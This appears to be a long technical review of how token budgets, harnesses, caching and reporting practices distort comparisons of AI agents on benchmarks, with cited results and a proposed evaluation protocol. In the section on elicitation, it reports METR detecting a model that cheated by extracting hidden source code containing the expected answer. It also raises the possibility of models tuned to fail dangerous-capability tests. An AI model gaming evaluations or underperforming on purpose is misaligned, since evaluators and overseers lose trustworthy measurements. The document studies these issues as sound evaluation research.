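How much a token cap matters depends on the benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models far larger token budgets than usual. They estimated that 250 turns on SWE-bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, and raising the budget from there to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On 12 research-level problems from FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. The two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones, so a tight cap would have made old and new models look more alike.

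### Caps on a single reply

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, offer a good example of a frozen budget contract. They ran 21 configurations, each a model with its host and settings, on simulated office tasks under the same limits:

- Each reply could have 1,024 tokens, and a reply that reached the cap ended the run.
- Each run could use 128,000 tokens.
- The agent could make two more tool calls than the task required, and take two more turns than that.
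- The harness stopped a run early once the remaining calls could no longer be enough.

The reply cap lowered scores most when the model saw a long list of tools. In the six configurations that hit the cap most often, going from 8 tool descriptions to 128 lowered scores by 43.7 points. When Xu and colleagues raised the cap to 16,384 tokens, the loss shrank to 2.7 points. Where hosts reported reasoning tokens, most of the first replies that hit the cap contained only reasoning.

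The drop in score didn't consistently follow model size. Under the 1,024-token cap, GLM-5.3 lost 53.5 points with the longer list, and the cheaper GLM-5.3 Flash lost 28.5. Among the Claude models, Haiku 5.5 lost 7.6 points and Opus 5.5 lost none. Hosts also count tokens towards the cap differently, so 1,024 isn't the same allowance on every host.

Using the same reasoning setting does not make models comparable either. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at three settings on 161 tasks and reported the share of tasks each solved in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8% at the low setting and 60.2% at the high one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4's lead therefore shrank from 25.5 percentage points to 4.3. Both models also wrote more than twice as many tokens at the high setting, a large increase in cost that the setting's name does not show.

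### Context windows

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) showed that a short context window can interact strongly with the harness. In the control condition, the harness kept the full record in the prompt and ended the run when the window was full. In the other condition, the harness shortened old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the newest four whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubled. This harness also corrected a few predictable command problems and told the model to change course when it repeated a failure.

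The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved completely.

| Window (tokens) | Full record | Shortened results |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The advantage disappeared with the widest window, which almost no run filled. With a 20,480-token window, the changed harness let the model keep working after the control had stopped, and it used 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the control. The comparison therefore keeps the window equal but not the computation. Lewis also tested the changes together, so it is unknown how much shortening alone contributed.

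The same package helped three other models by different amounts. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks to one, so the gap between two models under a tight window can depend on how the harness manages the record.

### Time and hardware

Lewis also stopped every attempt after 480 seconds, which may have affected the ranking. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8 in both conditions at the shortest window. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* allowed much more time, and there Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in all three harnesses on about 445 tasks. Lewis's Qwen3.8 model probably wrote more slowly than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because it uses all its parameters for every token while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion. The choice of tasks may also have favoured Qwen3.6, the model in the original comparison, because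 Lewis kept only tasks on which both conditions produced results within the limit.

An attempt that times out may still fail when given more time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode with a time limit per task more than six times as long. Timeouts fell from 12 to zero, but solved attempts rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89.

Hardware limits matter even when the model is hosted elsewhere, because the agent's commands need processors and memory. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises an Anthropic test in which the least and most generous hardware settings gave scores 6 points apart. A tight memory limit probably favours models that choose lightweight programs, and a model's size doesn't predict whether it will. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour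 limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

### An illustration: equal steps or equal spending?

This example uses real prices and invented scores. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) puts the effective price per million tokens at $0.09 for Qwen3 8B and $0.36 for Qwen3 32B. Suppose every step uses 10,000 tokens.

| Steps | 8B: cost per task | 8B: solved | 32B: cost per task | 32B: solved |
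|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.0045 | 10% | $0.018 | 20% |
| 20 | $0.018 | 34% | $0.072 | 50% |
| 80 | $0.072 | 55% | $0.288 | 60% |
| 320 | $0.288 | 57% | $1.152 | 62% |

With equal steps, the large model leads in every row, including by 16 points at 20 steps. But those 20 steps cost $0.072, which is enough to run the small model for 80 steps. It then scores 55%, so with equal spending it leads by 5 points. At $0.288 per task, the large model is ahead again, by 60% to 57%, because the small model has almost stopped improving. Which model leads at equal cost therefore depends on the amount spent, so a comparison "at equal cost" is hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't give that amount.

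Real steps don't all cost the same, because the harness usually resends the record with each call. If the first call has F input tokens and each step adds a more, n steps use

n × F + a × n(n − 1) / 2

input tokens in total. *What Does a Harness Buy?* measured F at about 17,100 and a at 937 for GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code. With those values, four times the input tokens of a 20-step run pay for about 51 steps, not 80. In the illustration, the small model's score would then lie somewhere between 34% and 55%, and it might no longer lead.

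*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that which worker model did better on the same dollar budget depended on the task. It gave teams of three worker agents $100 per task, with the same GPT-5.5 adviser. On a task called Git→Zig, GPT-5.4 mini workers scored 20.88 and GPT-5.5 workers 19.68. The GPT-5.5 workers did better on a task to make code run faster.

### Why repeated attempts can mislead

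An evaluator might spend the money saved on a cheap model on more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 76%. But a user needs one answer, and choosing among the four at random brings the success rate back to 30%. Extra attempts help only if the user has a way to recognise a correct one, such as tests that the agent may run. The benchmark's hidden tests can't serve this purpose, because the user won't have them.

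Attempts by one model aren't independent either. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts on 44% of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. If every attempt had had the model's average 21.6% chance of success, it would have failed all 32 on about 0.04% of the tasks.

The share of tasks solved by at least one of two runs equals their average score plus half the share of tasks on which they disagree. On the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the median disagreement was 13% between two runs of the same configuration and 26% between different models in the same harness. Even if someone always picks the right answer, a second run therefore adds about 7 points to the average score, and combining two different models adds about 13.

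McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was right. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. The 9.3-point gain still depends on the answer key, because the scorer used it to find the right submission. When only the first or last submission counted in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro.

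### How much more can one harness cost than another?

The number of tasks a model can solve on a fixed token budget also depends on the harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, mostly within error. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose: 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 1.55 million against 37,000 with MiniMax M2.5.

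The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Vats and Golev took Goose's tokens from a single total that Goose reports, while the figures for the other two harnesses are sums of prompt, output and cached tokens. Goose's total is roughly 500 to 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-swe-agent, a much lighter harness, sends about 1,400 tokens with its first call in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Goose's total may therefore leave out most of the text that Goose resends. Goose and OpenHands were also limited to 40 turns. OpenCode had no such limit, but most of its runs stayed below 40.

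Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap. They compared harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a harness designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general harness at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this to about two years of falling prices, at a tenfold fall per year. Most of their comparisons use the same general harness as the baseline, and some specialised harnesses raised accuracy only by using many more tokens.

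Studies that priced each run from its own tokens found smaller gaps. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the most expensive of three harnesses cost, with some models, under 10% more than the cheapest, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* reports gaps of 1.8 to 5.0 times across 22 harnesses. Runta sells the environments in which the agents ran, but it has no obvious reason to understate the gap. The cheapest harness in Runta's evaluation also changed with the model. Codex had the lowest cost per task with GLM-5.3 but ranked 16th of 22 with Kimi K3.

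### Which limit ended the run?

If a report doesn't record how each run ended, readers can mistake a budget problem for a lack of ability. In Xu and colleagues' study, 91.5% of failures ended at a harness limit and 5.5% with a wrong conclusion. Their grader labelled 849 failures as errors in choosing a tool, but none of those runs contained a tool call, and 838 had hit the reply cap. The models solved 85% of tasks that needed 14 calls in sequence and none that needed 30. This drop may not reflect a limit on planning, because 69 of the 80 longest runs had exceeded the 128,000-token budget.

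For each model, an evaluator should separately count the runs that hit each limit, the runs that the model ended itself, and the runs that a provider error cut off. A run that hits a limit might have failed even with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's failures on a cybersecurity benchmark came when it ran out of tokens, yet much larger budgets barely helped it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents' results improved substantially without the 5-million-token limit, while others' didn't. To check whether a limit caused the failures, the evaluator can rerun a sample of the stopped tasks with a higher cap for every model.

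### Plotting accuracy against cost

A curve of accuracy against cost avoids having to choose one budget. The evaluator runs each model with a generous cap and records the cumulative cost after every call. If yᵢ is 1 when attempt i succeeds and 0 when it fails, and cᵢ is its cost when it submits its answer, the score at budget b over N attempts is

S(b) = (1/N) × (number of attempts with yᵢ = 1 and cᵢ ≤ b)

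The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. Each curve should stop at the highest budget the evaluator allowed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets that they all share.

An evaluator who cuts finished runs at a lower budget assumes that the agent would have worked the same way if it had known about the limit. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cut runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses this way. Without a limit, the harnesses scored between 82.7% and 82.9%. At about 7,900 output tokens per task, they scored 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7%, and those that usually wrote less scored higher. An agent that knew its budget might have finished sooner, so the evaluator should check at least one of the lower-budget scores by running the agent with a real cap.

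If each configuration has only one run, it is plotted as a single point at its average cost per task, including failed runs. The Pareto frontier is the line joining the points that no other configuration beats on both cost and accuracy. The plot needs error bars because small steps along this line are often noise. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 steps to a more expensive and apparently more accurate agent, across seven benchmarks, and couldn't statistically confirm the improvement in 27 of them.

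Cost per solved task is a useful summary, but it can't replace the plot. If one model solves 10 of 100 tasks for $1 in total and another solves 60 for $12, the first costs $0.10 per solved task and the second costs $0.20. The first model is cheaper by this measure, but it is no use to someone who needs the other 50 tasks done.

### Prices and cached tokens

Dollar figures go out of date when a host changes its prices, and they depend heavily on caching. Because each call repeats most of the previous one, a host can store the processed text and charge less for reusing it. The cost of a run is

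cost = U × p_U + K × p_K + O × p_O

where U, K and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and each p is the matching price.

On 1 September 2026, GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million uncached input tokens, $0.075 per million cached input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Stateless Language Agents*. A run with a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost about $0.23 if 90% of the input was cached, and $0.84 if none was. For the cached run, an evaluator who ignored caching would report more than three times its actual cost.

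Hosts discount cached tokens by different amounts. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han), a cached token cost 29% of the full input price from the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% from DeepSeek. When Liu and Han applied each company's prices to the other's token counts, the harnesses stayed in the same order by cost, but the gaps between them changed.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached tokens in full towards its budgets of 100 million tokens. It argues that the total and uncached counts grow in proportion over a long run, so including cached tokens only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. That argument holds for the shape of one curve, but the curves of two models with different cache rates would shift by different distances, which could change which model leads at a given budget.

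Along with any dollar figure, an evaluator should report each model's three token counts, number of calls, host, and dated price list. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at current prices. A model that runs on the evaluator's own machine has no list price, so the evaluator should report the type of hardware and the hours it ran alongside the token counts.

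## Should every model get the same harness or the one that suits it best?

Even with equal budgets, an evaluator has to decide which harness each model runs in. A locked-harness comparison runs every model in the same harness and shows which does better there. A best-harness comparison runs each model in the harness that suits it best and shows what each can do when well supported. A factorial comparison runs every model in each of several harnesses and shows how much the result depends on the harness.

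These designs can rank different models first on the same data. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on Online Mind2Web's 300 tasks on live websites in two harnesses. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use drives the browser through an automation library.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 32% | 42% |
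| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 40% | 40% |

GPT-5 scores about five points higher than Sonnet 4 when both use SeeAct, but eight points lower when both use Browser-Use. When each model uses its best harness, GPT-5 leads by two points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's run in SeeAct cost $171, while Sonnet 4's in Browser-Use cost $1,577.

### One harness for every model

In a locked comparison, every model runs in the same harness, so a difference in harness can't explain a gap between two models. The design is also cheap and easy to repeat. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found only two benchmarks where anyone had run four or more of their models in the same harness.

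Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-swe-agent usually enough for comparing models. It warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the set-up to raise the score on that test. But it reports that switching harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15% (presumably percentage points). A standard harness therefore avoids unfair per-model tuning, but the comparison can still be unfair because the harness may suit one model much better than the others.

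The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, shows how large that second effect can be. Kapoor and colleagues did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a specialised harness with a general one that keeps the same set-up everywhere. The specialised harness did better for 9 of 12 model configurations on the research-reproduction tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, and for 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the SWE-bench Verified Mini scores.

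| Model | SWE-agent (specialised) | General harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 10% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |

The OpenAI models lost the most in the general harness. o4-mini tied with Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent but trailed it by 36 points in the general harness. o3 scored zero in the general harness, although it solved 23 of the same 50 tasks in SWE-agent. Its run in the general harness cost $586, so the model was clearly active, and a mismatch between model and harness explains the zero better than a lack of coding ability does. A leaderboard that used only the general harness would have correctly reported how the models performed in it, but would have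 badly misled readers about how well OpenAI's models can program.

A specialised harness doesn't suit every model either. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning effort scored 38% in the general harness and 24% in the specialised one.

For some purposes, the drop is the result that matters. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* tests whether one agent can handle many kinds of job without anyone customising it, and an agent that does much worse in a new setting fails that test. But the same drop does not measure how well the model writes code.

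Models that share a harness also share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues first ran the airline tasks of tau-bench in a harness from the benchmark's repository. After spending about $1,000, they found that the harness's worked examples included real test tasks, so they threw the results out. Other faults affect only some models. For example, AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Opus 4.1 followed it so literally that it withheld answers it had found.

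Maintaining a locked comparison takes work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, changed its task suite and evaluation software in January 2026. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available and others needed changes to the harness. Scores can also change under the same harness name. Kapoor and colleagues' paper reports 54% for Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent, while Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 68% for the same model and harness, with no explanation beside it.

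### What a model can do with good support

Safety evaluators have a different aim. They want to know whether a model could do something dangerous, and a low score from a poor harness would be falsely reassuring. METR (2024) gives three reasons to put effort into elicitation:

- Someone may improve the model later by fine-tuning it or building better tools, especially if its weights are public or stolen.
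- If many people use the model, some of them will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of.
- A developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

For this purpose, METR recommends the highest-performing version of the harness available. Even then, the score is in one sense a lower bound, because nobody can rule out a better harness. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI says that if performance is still improving when elicitation has gone as far as is feasible, the report should call the result "only a lower-bound estimate". OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on cyberattack exercises by up to 59%, and performance was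 still rising at the larger budget.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (timed on human experts) at which an agent succeeds half the time. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR accepted that another harness might give a longer time horizon than the 2 hours 42 minutes it measured. But it treats such estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, because agents rarely do as well in messy real settings as on benchmarks. The same result can therefore be a lower bound on the best possible score on METR's tasks and a rough upper bound on how well the agent would do outside them.

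A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct harness and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust. It also believes the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who tunes prompts only for a higher score could unintentionally encourage cheating.

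The main objection to comparing models in their best harnesses is that the gap between two models can then come from the harnesses as well as the models. Choosing each model's harness from its test results also inflates its score, as does choosing its tool interface that way. METR built an extreme case, an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The imaginary agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, far above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but METR warns that much of the advantage is luck.

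For ranking models in a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends a shared harness, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, rather than one optimised for each model. It considers a custom harness for every model and task ideal in principle but impractical, and asks evaluators who compare separately optimised set-ups to label the result a comparison of systems.

OpenAI suggests its own harness, Codex, as a possible shared harness for coding agents. An evaluator comparing OpenAI's models with anyone else's should probably choose a harness that none of the developers made. Even if Codex gave OpenAI's models no advantage, readers would have to take that on trust.

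### Do models work best in their makers' harnesses?

The strongest evidence that a model's score depends on its harness comes from a team at Princeton University. In late 2025, the team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, the specialised harness the team used for every model. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then got a much higher score with the same model in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms the result and compares three other models. Princeton's *Claude Code* page lists the exact Claude Code scores.

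| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |

Opus 4.1 drops from first place to last, but its score falls by only four tasks out of 45, which could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is unlikely to be chance, because McNemar's test gives p below 0.02 whatever the task-by-task results were.

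The team later checked the answers from Opus 4.5 in Claude Code by hand and corrected faulty grading, which raised its score to 95%. The leaderboard has no hand-checked score for any other pair of model and harness, so the fair comparison is still 78% against 42%.

The Princeton team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may now hinder stronger ones. Neither fully explains the results, because Sonnet 4 gained 13 points while Opus 4.1, which came out later, gained nothing.

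By contrast, METR (2026) found no clear advantage for model developers' own harnesses. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which separate model calls give advice, propose actions and rate them. It then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

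Even GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which shares a name with OpenAI's Codex harness, did worse in that harness. METR estimated the model's time horizon in Codex at under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its main estimate, though it couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working. Product harnesses usually have a person checking in, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user.

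These results may differ because CORE-Agent was a poor match for Opus 4.5, rather than because Claude Code was an exceptionally good one. The Princeton team built both CORE-Agent and its general harness with the smolagents library, and Opus 4.5 did badly in both, scoring 33% in the general one according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. METR's harnesses may have given the model what it needed. This is only a guess, because the tasks were different too.

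To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of a model, only one of them in its maker's harness, and run both in several harnesses. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, evaluators have no good reason to assume that the maker's harness is best for a model, and they should try at least one alternative.

METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, a harness can favour one company's models even when nobody optimised it for either company's.

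### Honest scores and biased rankings

A ranking can be wrong even if every score in it is honest. Let Cᵢ be the score that model i would reach with the best possible support, and gᵢ its elicitation gap, the points it loses because the actual set-up falls short of that. Leaving chance aside, the difference between two measured scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (C₁ − C₂) − (g₁ − g₂)

A model's score is a valid lower bound on what it can do, but the difference between two models' scores is not a bound on the difference in their abilities. Suppose two models could both reach 70%. A developer spends weeks tuning the harness for its own model and gets 68%, then runs a rival model once with default settings and gets 60%. Both scores are accurate, but the developer's table shows an 8-point lead between models that could do equally well.

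Luck can widen the false lead. If the developer tries 20 equally good configurations of its own model, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average if the errors are independent.

Launch announcements are especially open to this bias. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the benchmark tables for four models released around the start of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the announced scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each company reported its own model's score under its own, partly disclosed conditions, so these scores don't form a single leaderboard.

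The scores for rival models came from several places:

- Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard run by the company DataCurve. Those rival scores may share a harness with one another, but that doesn't establish that the new models ran in it.
- Google took its rivals' Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from that benchmark's official leaderboard, and Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, from Anthropic's announcement.
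- OpenAI's table repeats a run of four Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Anthropic's table, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying.

Marie's analysis therefore doesn't identify a single comparison between a new model and its rivals that clearly used one harness.

Companies also report different scores for the same model. Meta's table gives Opus 5 a score of 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic's and Google's both give 75.4%. The difference is larger on AutomationBench, where Opus 5 goes from 26.9% in Anthropic's table to 50.3% in Meta's, and GPT-5.6 Sol goes from 19.6% to 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both AutomationBench tables, but a reader who took one model's score from each could make either model look far better.

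When a company reuses a rival's published scores, it may compare an older or lower-effort result with its own model running on the newest harness at the highest reasoning effort. Marie objects to this mismatch but not to reusing published scores, which can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar set-up.

A best-harness table can at least show such differences. Snorkel AI's code-quality leaderboard lists each model's harness, harness version and reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex leads with 32.1% of 196 checkpoints, followed by GPT-6 Astra in a later version of Codex with 31.6%, a difference of one checkpoint. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code comes third with 29.6%, but it ran at medium effort and cost about a quarter as much per checkpoint.

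### Running every combination

A factorial comparison contains the other two designs. Each column of the grid is a locked comparison, and the best score in each row gives a best-harness comparison, though a slightly inflated one. The grid can also help someone who has already chosen a model to pick a harness. *Harness Leaderboard*, by joelniklaus, ranks coding harnesses for whichever model the reader selects.

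Running every model in every harness is expensive. Five models in four harnesses need 20 benchmark runs, compared with five if they all share one harness. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web at all because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, and they could afford only a single run of most configurations. Even a full grid shows only how the models perform in the harnesses tested.

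### One locked result and one tuned result

An evaluator who can't run every model in every harness can run each model twice, once in a shared harness and once in a harness tuned for it. METR's usual procedure is the closest existing example of the tuned run. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff try a new model on a small set of development tasks, choose a harness (ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex or another) and fix obvious faults. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

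A version for comparing models could work like this:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. Keep tasks from the same project or template together, so that tuning can't pick up details of the test.
2. Choose the shared harness before running any model on the test set. It should come from none of the developers involved, and a short trial should confirm that every model can operate it.
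3. Give every model the same tuning allowance on the development set, with the same list of candidate harnesses, number of trial runs and hours of staff time. The list should include each developer's own harness.
4. Freeze both set-ups for each model, including prompts, tools, software versions and limits.
5. Run both on the test set and publish both scores, whichever is higher.

METR's 2024 guidelines help evaluators decide what to fix during tuning. They separate spurious failures, such as a harness that cuts off the task instructions, from real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. A third group is trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task may harm another. METR lets evaluators repair spurious failures even during the final test. In a comparison, that would again allow unequal effort across models, so it is safer to apply each repair to every model and rerun them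 all. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

Equal effort is hard to achieve. Twenty hours of tuning will achieve more with a harness the evaluator already knows, and the same number of trial runs costs more with an expensive model. Developers may also give different amounts of help. OpenAI, for instance, gives outside evaluators a guide to setting up Codex, so an evaluator should ask the other developers for similar advice. Equal effort prevents the evaluator from favouring one model, but it doesn't make the elicitation gaps equal, because some models are harder to tune.

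A small development set can detect only large improvements. With 50 tasks, and two set-ups whose outcomes differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 6 points, so a gain has to exceed 12 points to be clearly more than chance. Tuning on 50 tasks would catch a breakdown like o3's score of zero in the general harness, but it wouldn't reliably show which of two working harnesses is better. That may be enough, since breakdowns distort a comparison most.

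The evaluator should also check for overfitting. If a model scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the tuning may have fitted the development tasks in particular. In that case, METR suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version. To avoid overfitting in its own work, METR used a new set of tasks when it measured how much its elicitation had helped.

If one model leads clearly both in a shared harness and when each model has a harness tuned for it, the choice of harness probably isn't responsible for its lead. If it leads only in the shared harness, that harness may suit the other model poorly, and the tuned scores are a better guide to what the two can do. If it leads only after tuning, someone who plans to use a standard harness unchanged has little reason to prefer that model.

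## What should a report disclose, and what do published reports leave out?

Readers can tell a locked comparison from a tuned one only if the evaluator describes how each model ran. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that the papers introducing the best-known agent benchmarks left much of this out. They began the audit after examining two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. The two evaluators had used different harnesses, and the official harness had since changed, so it was hard to establish which version had been used.

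### Twelve papers and five fields

Eight of the audited papers introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena. The other four introduced older static benchmarks, such as MMLU, which give the model no tools. One auditor scored each paper, together with its public code repository, on five fields:

- Benchmark identity: the version, the tasks used and the version of the grader.
- Harness specification: the harness and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the environment image.
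- Inference settings: the model, server software, sampling settings, number of attempts and date.
- Cost reporting: tokens, tool calls, time or money.
- Failure breakdown: how many attempts failed for each kind of reason.

A field scores 1 if the paper discloses it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. A paper's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the applicable fields.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
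|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost reporting | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what its runs cost or identified its environment image exactly. An environment image is a packaged copy of the software the agent works in. Developers often identify an image by a tag such as "latest", but they can later move the tag to a different image. A digest identifies the image exactly because it is computed from the image's contents and changes whenever they do. Several of the papers relied on tags, and many gave neither a tag nor a digest.

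The AgentBench paper had the highest score of the eight, at 0.70. It reports how often runs exceeded a limit, used an invalid format or attempted an invalid action. The SWE-bench and GAIA papers scored 0.20.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They conclude that harnesses should record the missing details automatically, and that this would help more than stricter peer review. They wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source harnesses save these details after every run.

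### How far to trust the audit

The scores depend on one person's judgment, and some look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1, although both specified greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) and a single attempt per task, and neither named the server software for its open models. On cost, the SWE-bench paper got 0 because it reported only the computation used in training, while MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got 1 for reporting much the same thing. Giving MBPP a 0 as well would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59.

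The harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. The agent papers average 0.44 on that field, and without it their overall score would fall from 0.38 to 0.36.

The auditor scored two papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, from their abstracts and repositories because the web versions of the full texts failed to load, so those scores may be too low. The twelve well-known papers in the audit can't represent the whole literature. They introduced the benchmarks, but most benchmark results people quote today come from leaderboards and launch announcements, which the audit didn't cover.

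Finally, the audit measures only what papers disclose. Careful researchers may have left out details that nobody asked for, and a paper that scores 1 on every field could still describe a bad experiment.

### What the proposed standards cover

Several groups have proposed lists of what evaluators should disclose. The table compares the three that are easiest to set side by side.

| Proposal | Harness and tools | Prompts | Budgets | Uncertainty |
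|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Version, tool list and environment digest | Text of the system prompt, or its digest | Limits on steps, tokens or time, plus the cost | Number of attempts, but no margin of error |
| Harness Card, from Zhang and colleagues | Tools, error messages, retries, memory, checks and permissions | How the harness orders and shortens the context, but not the system prompt's text | Steps, time and context window, but not cost | In a separate protocol |
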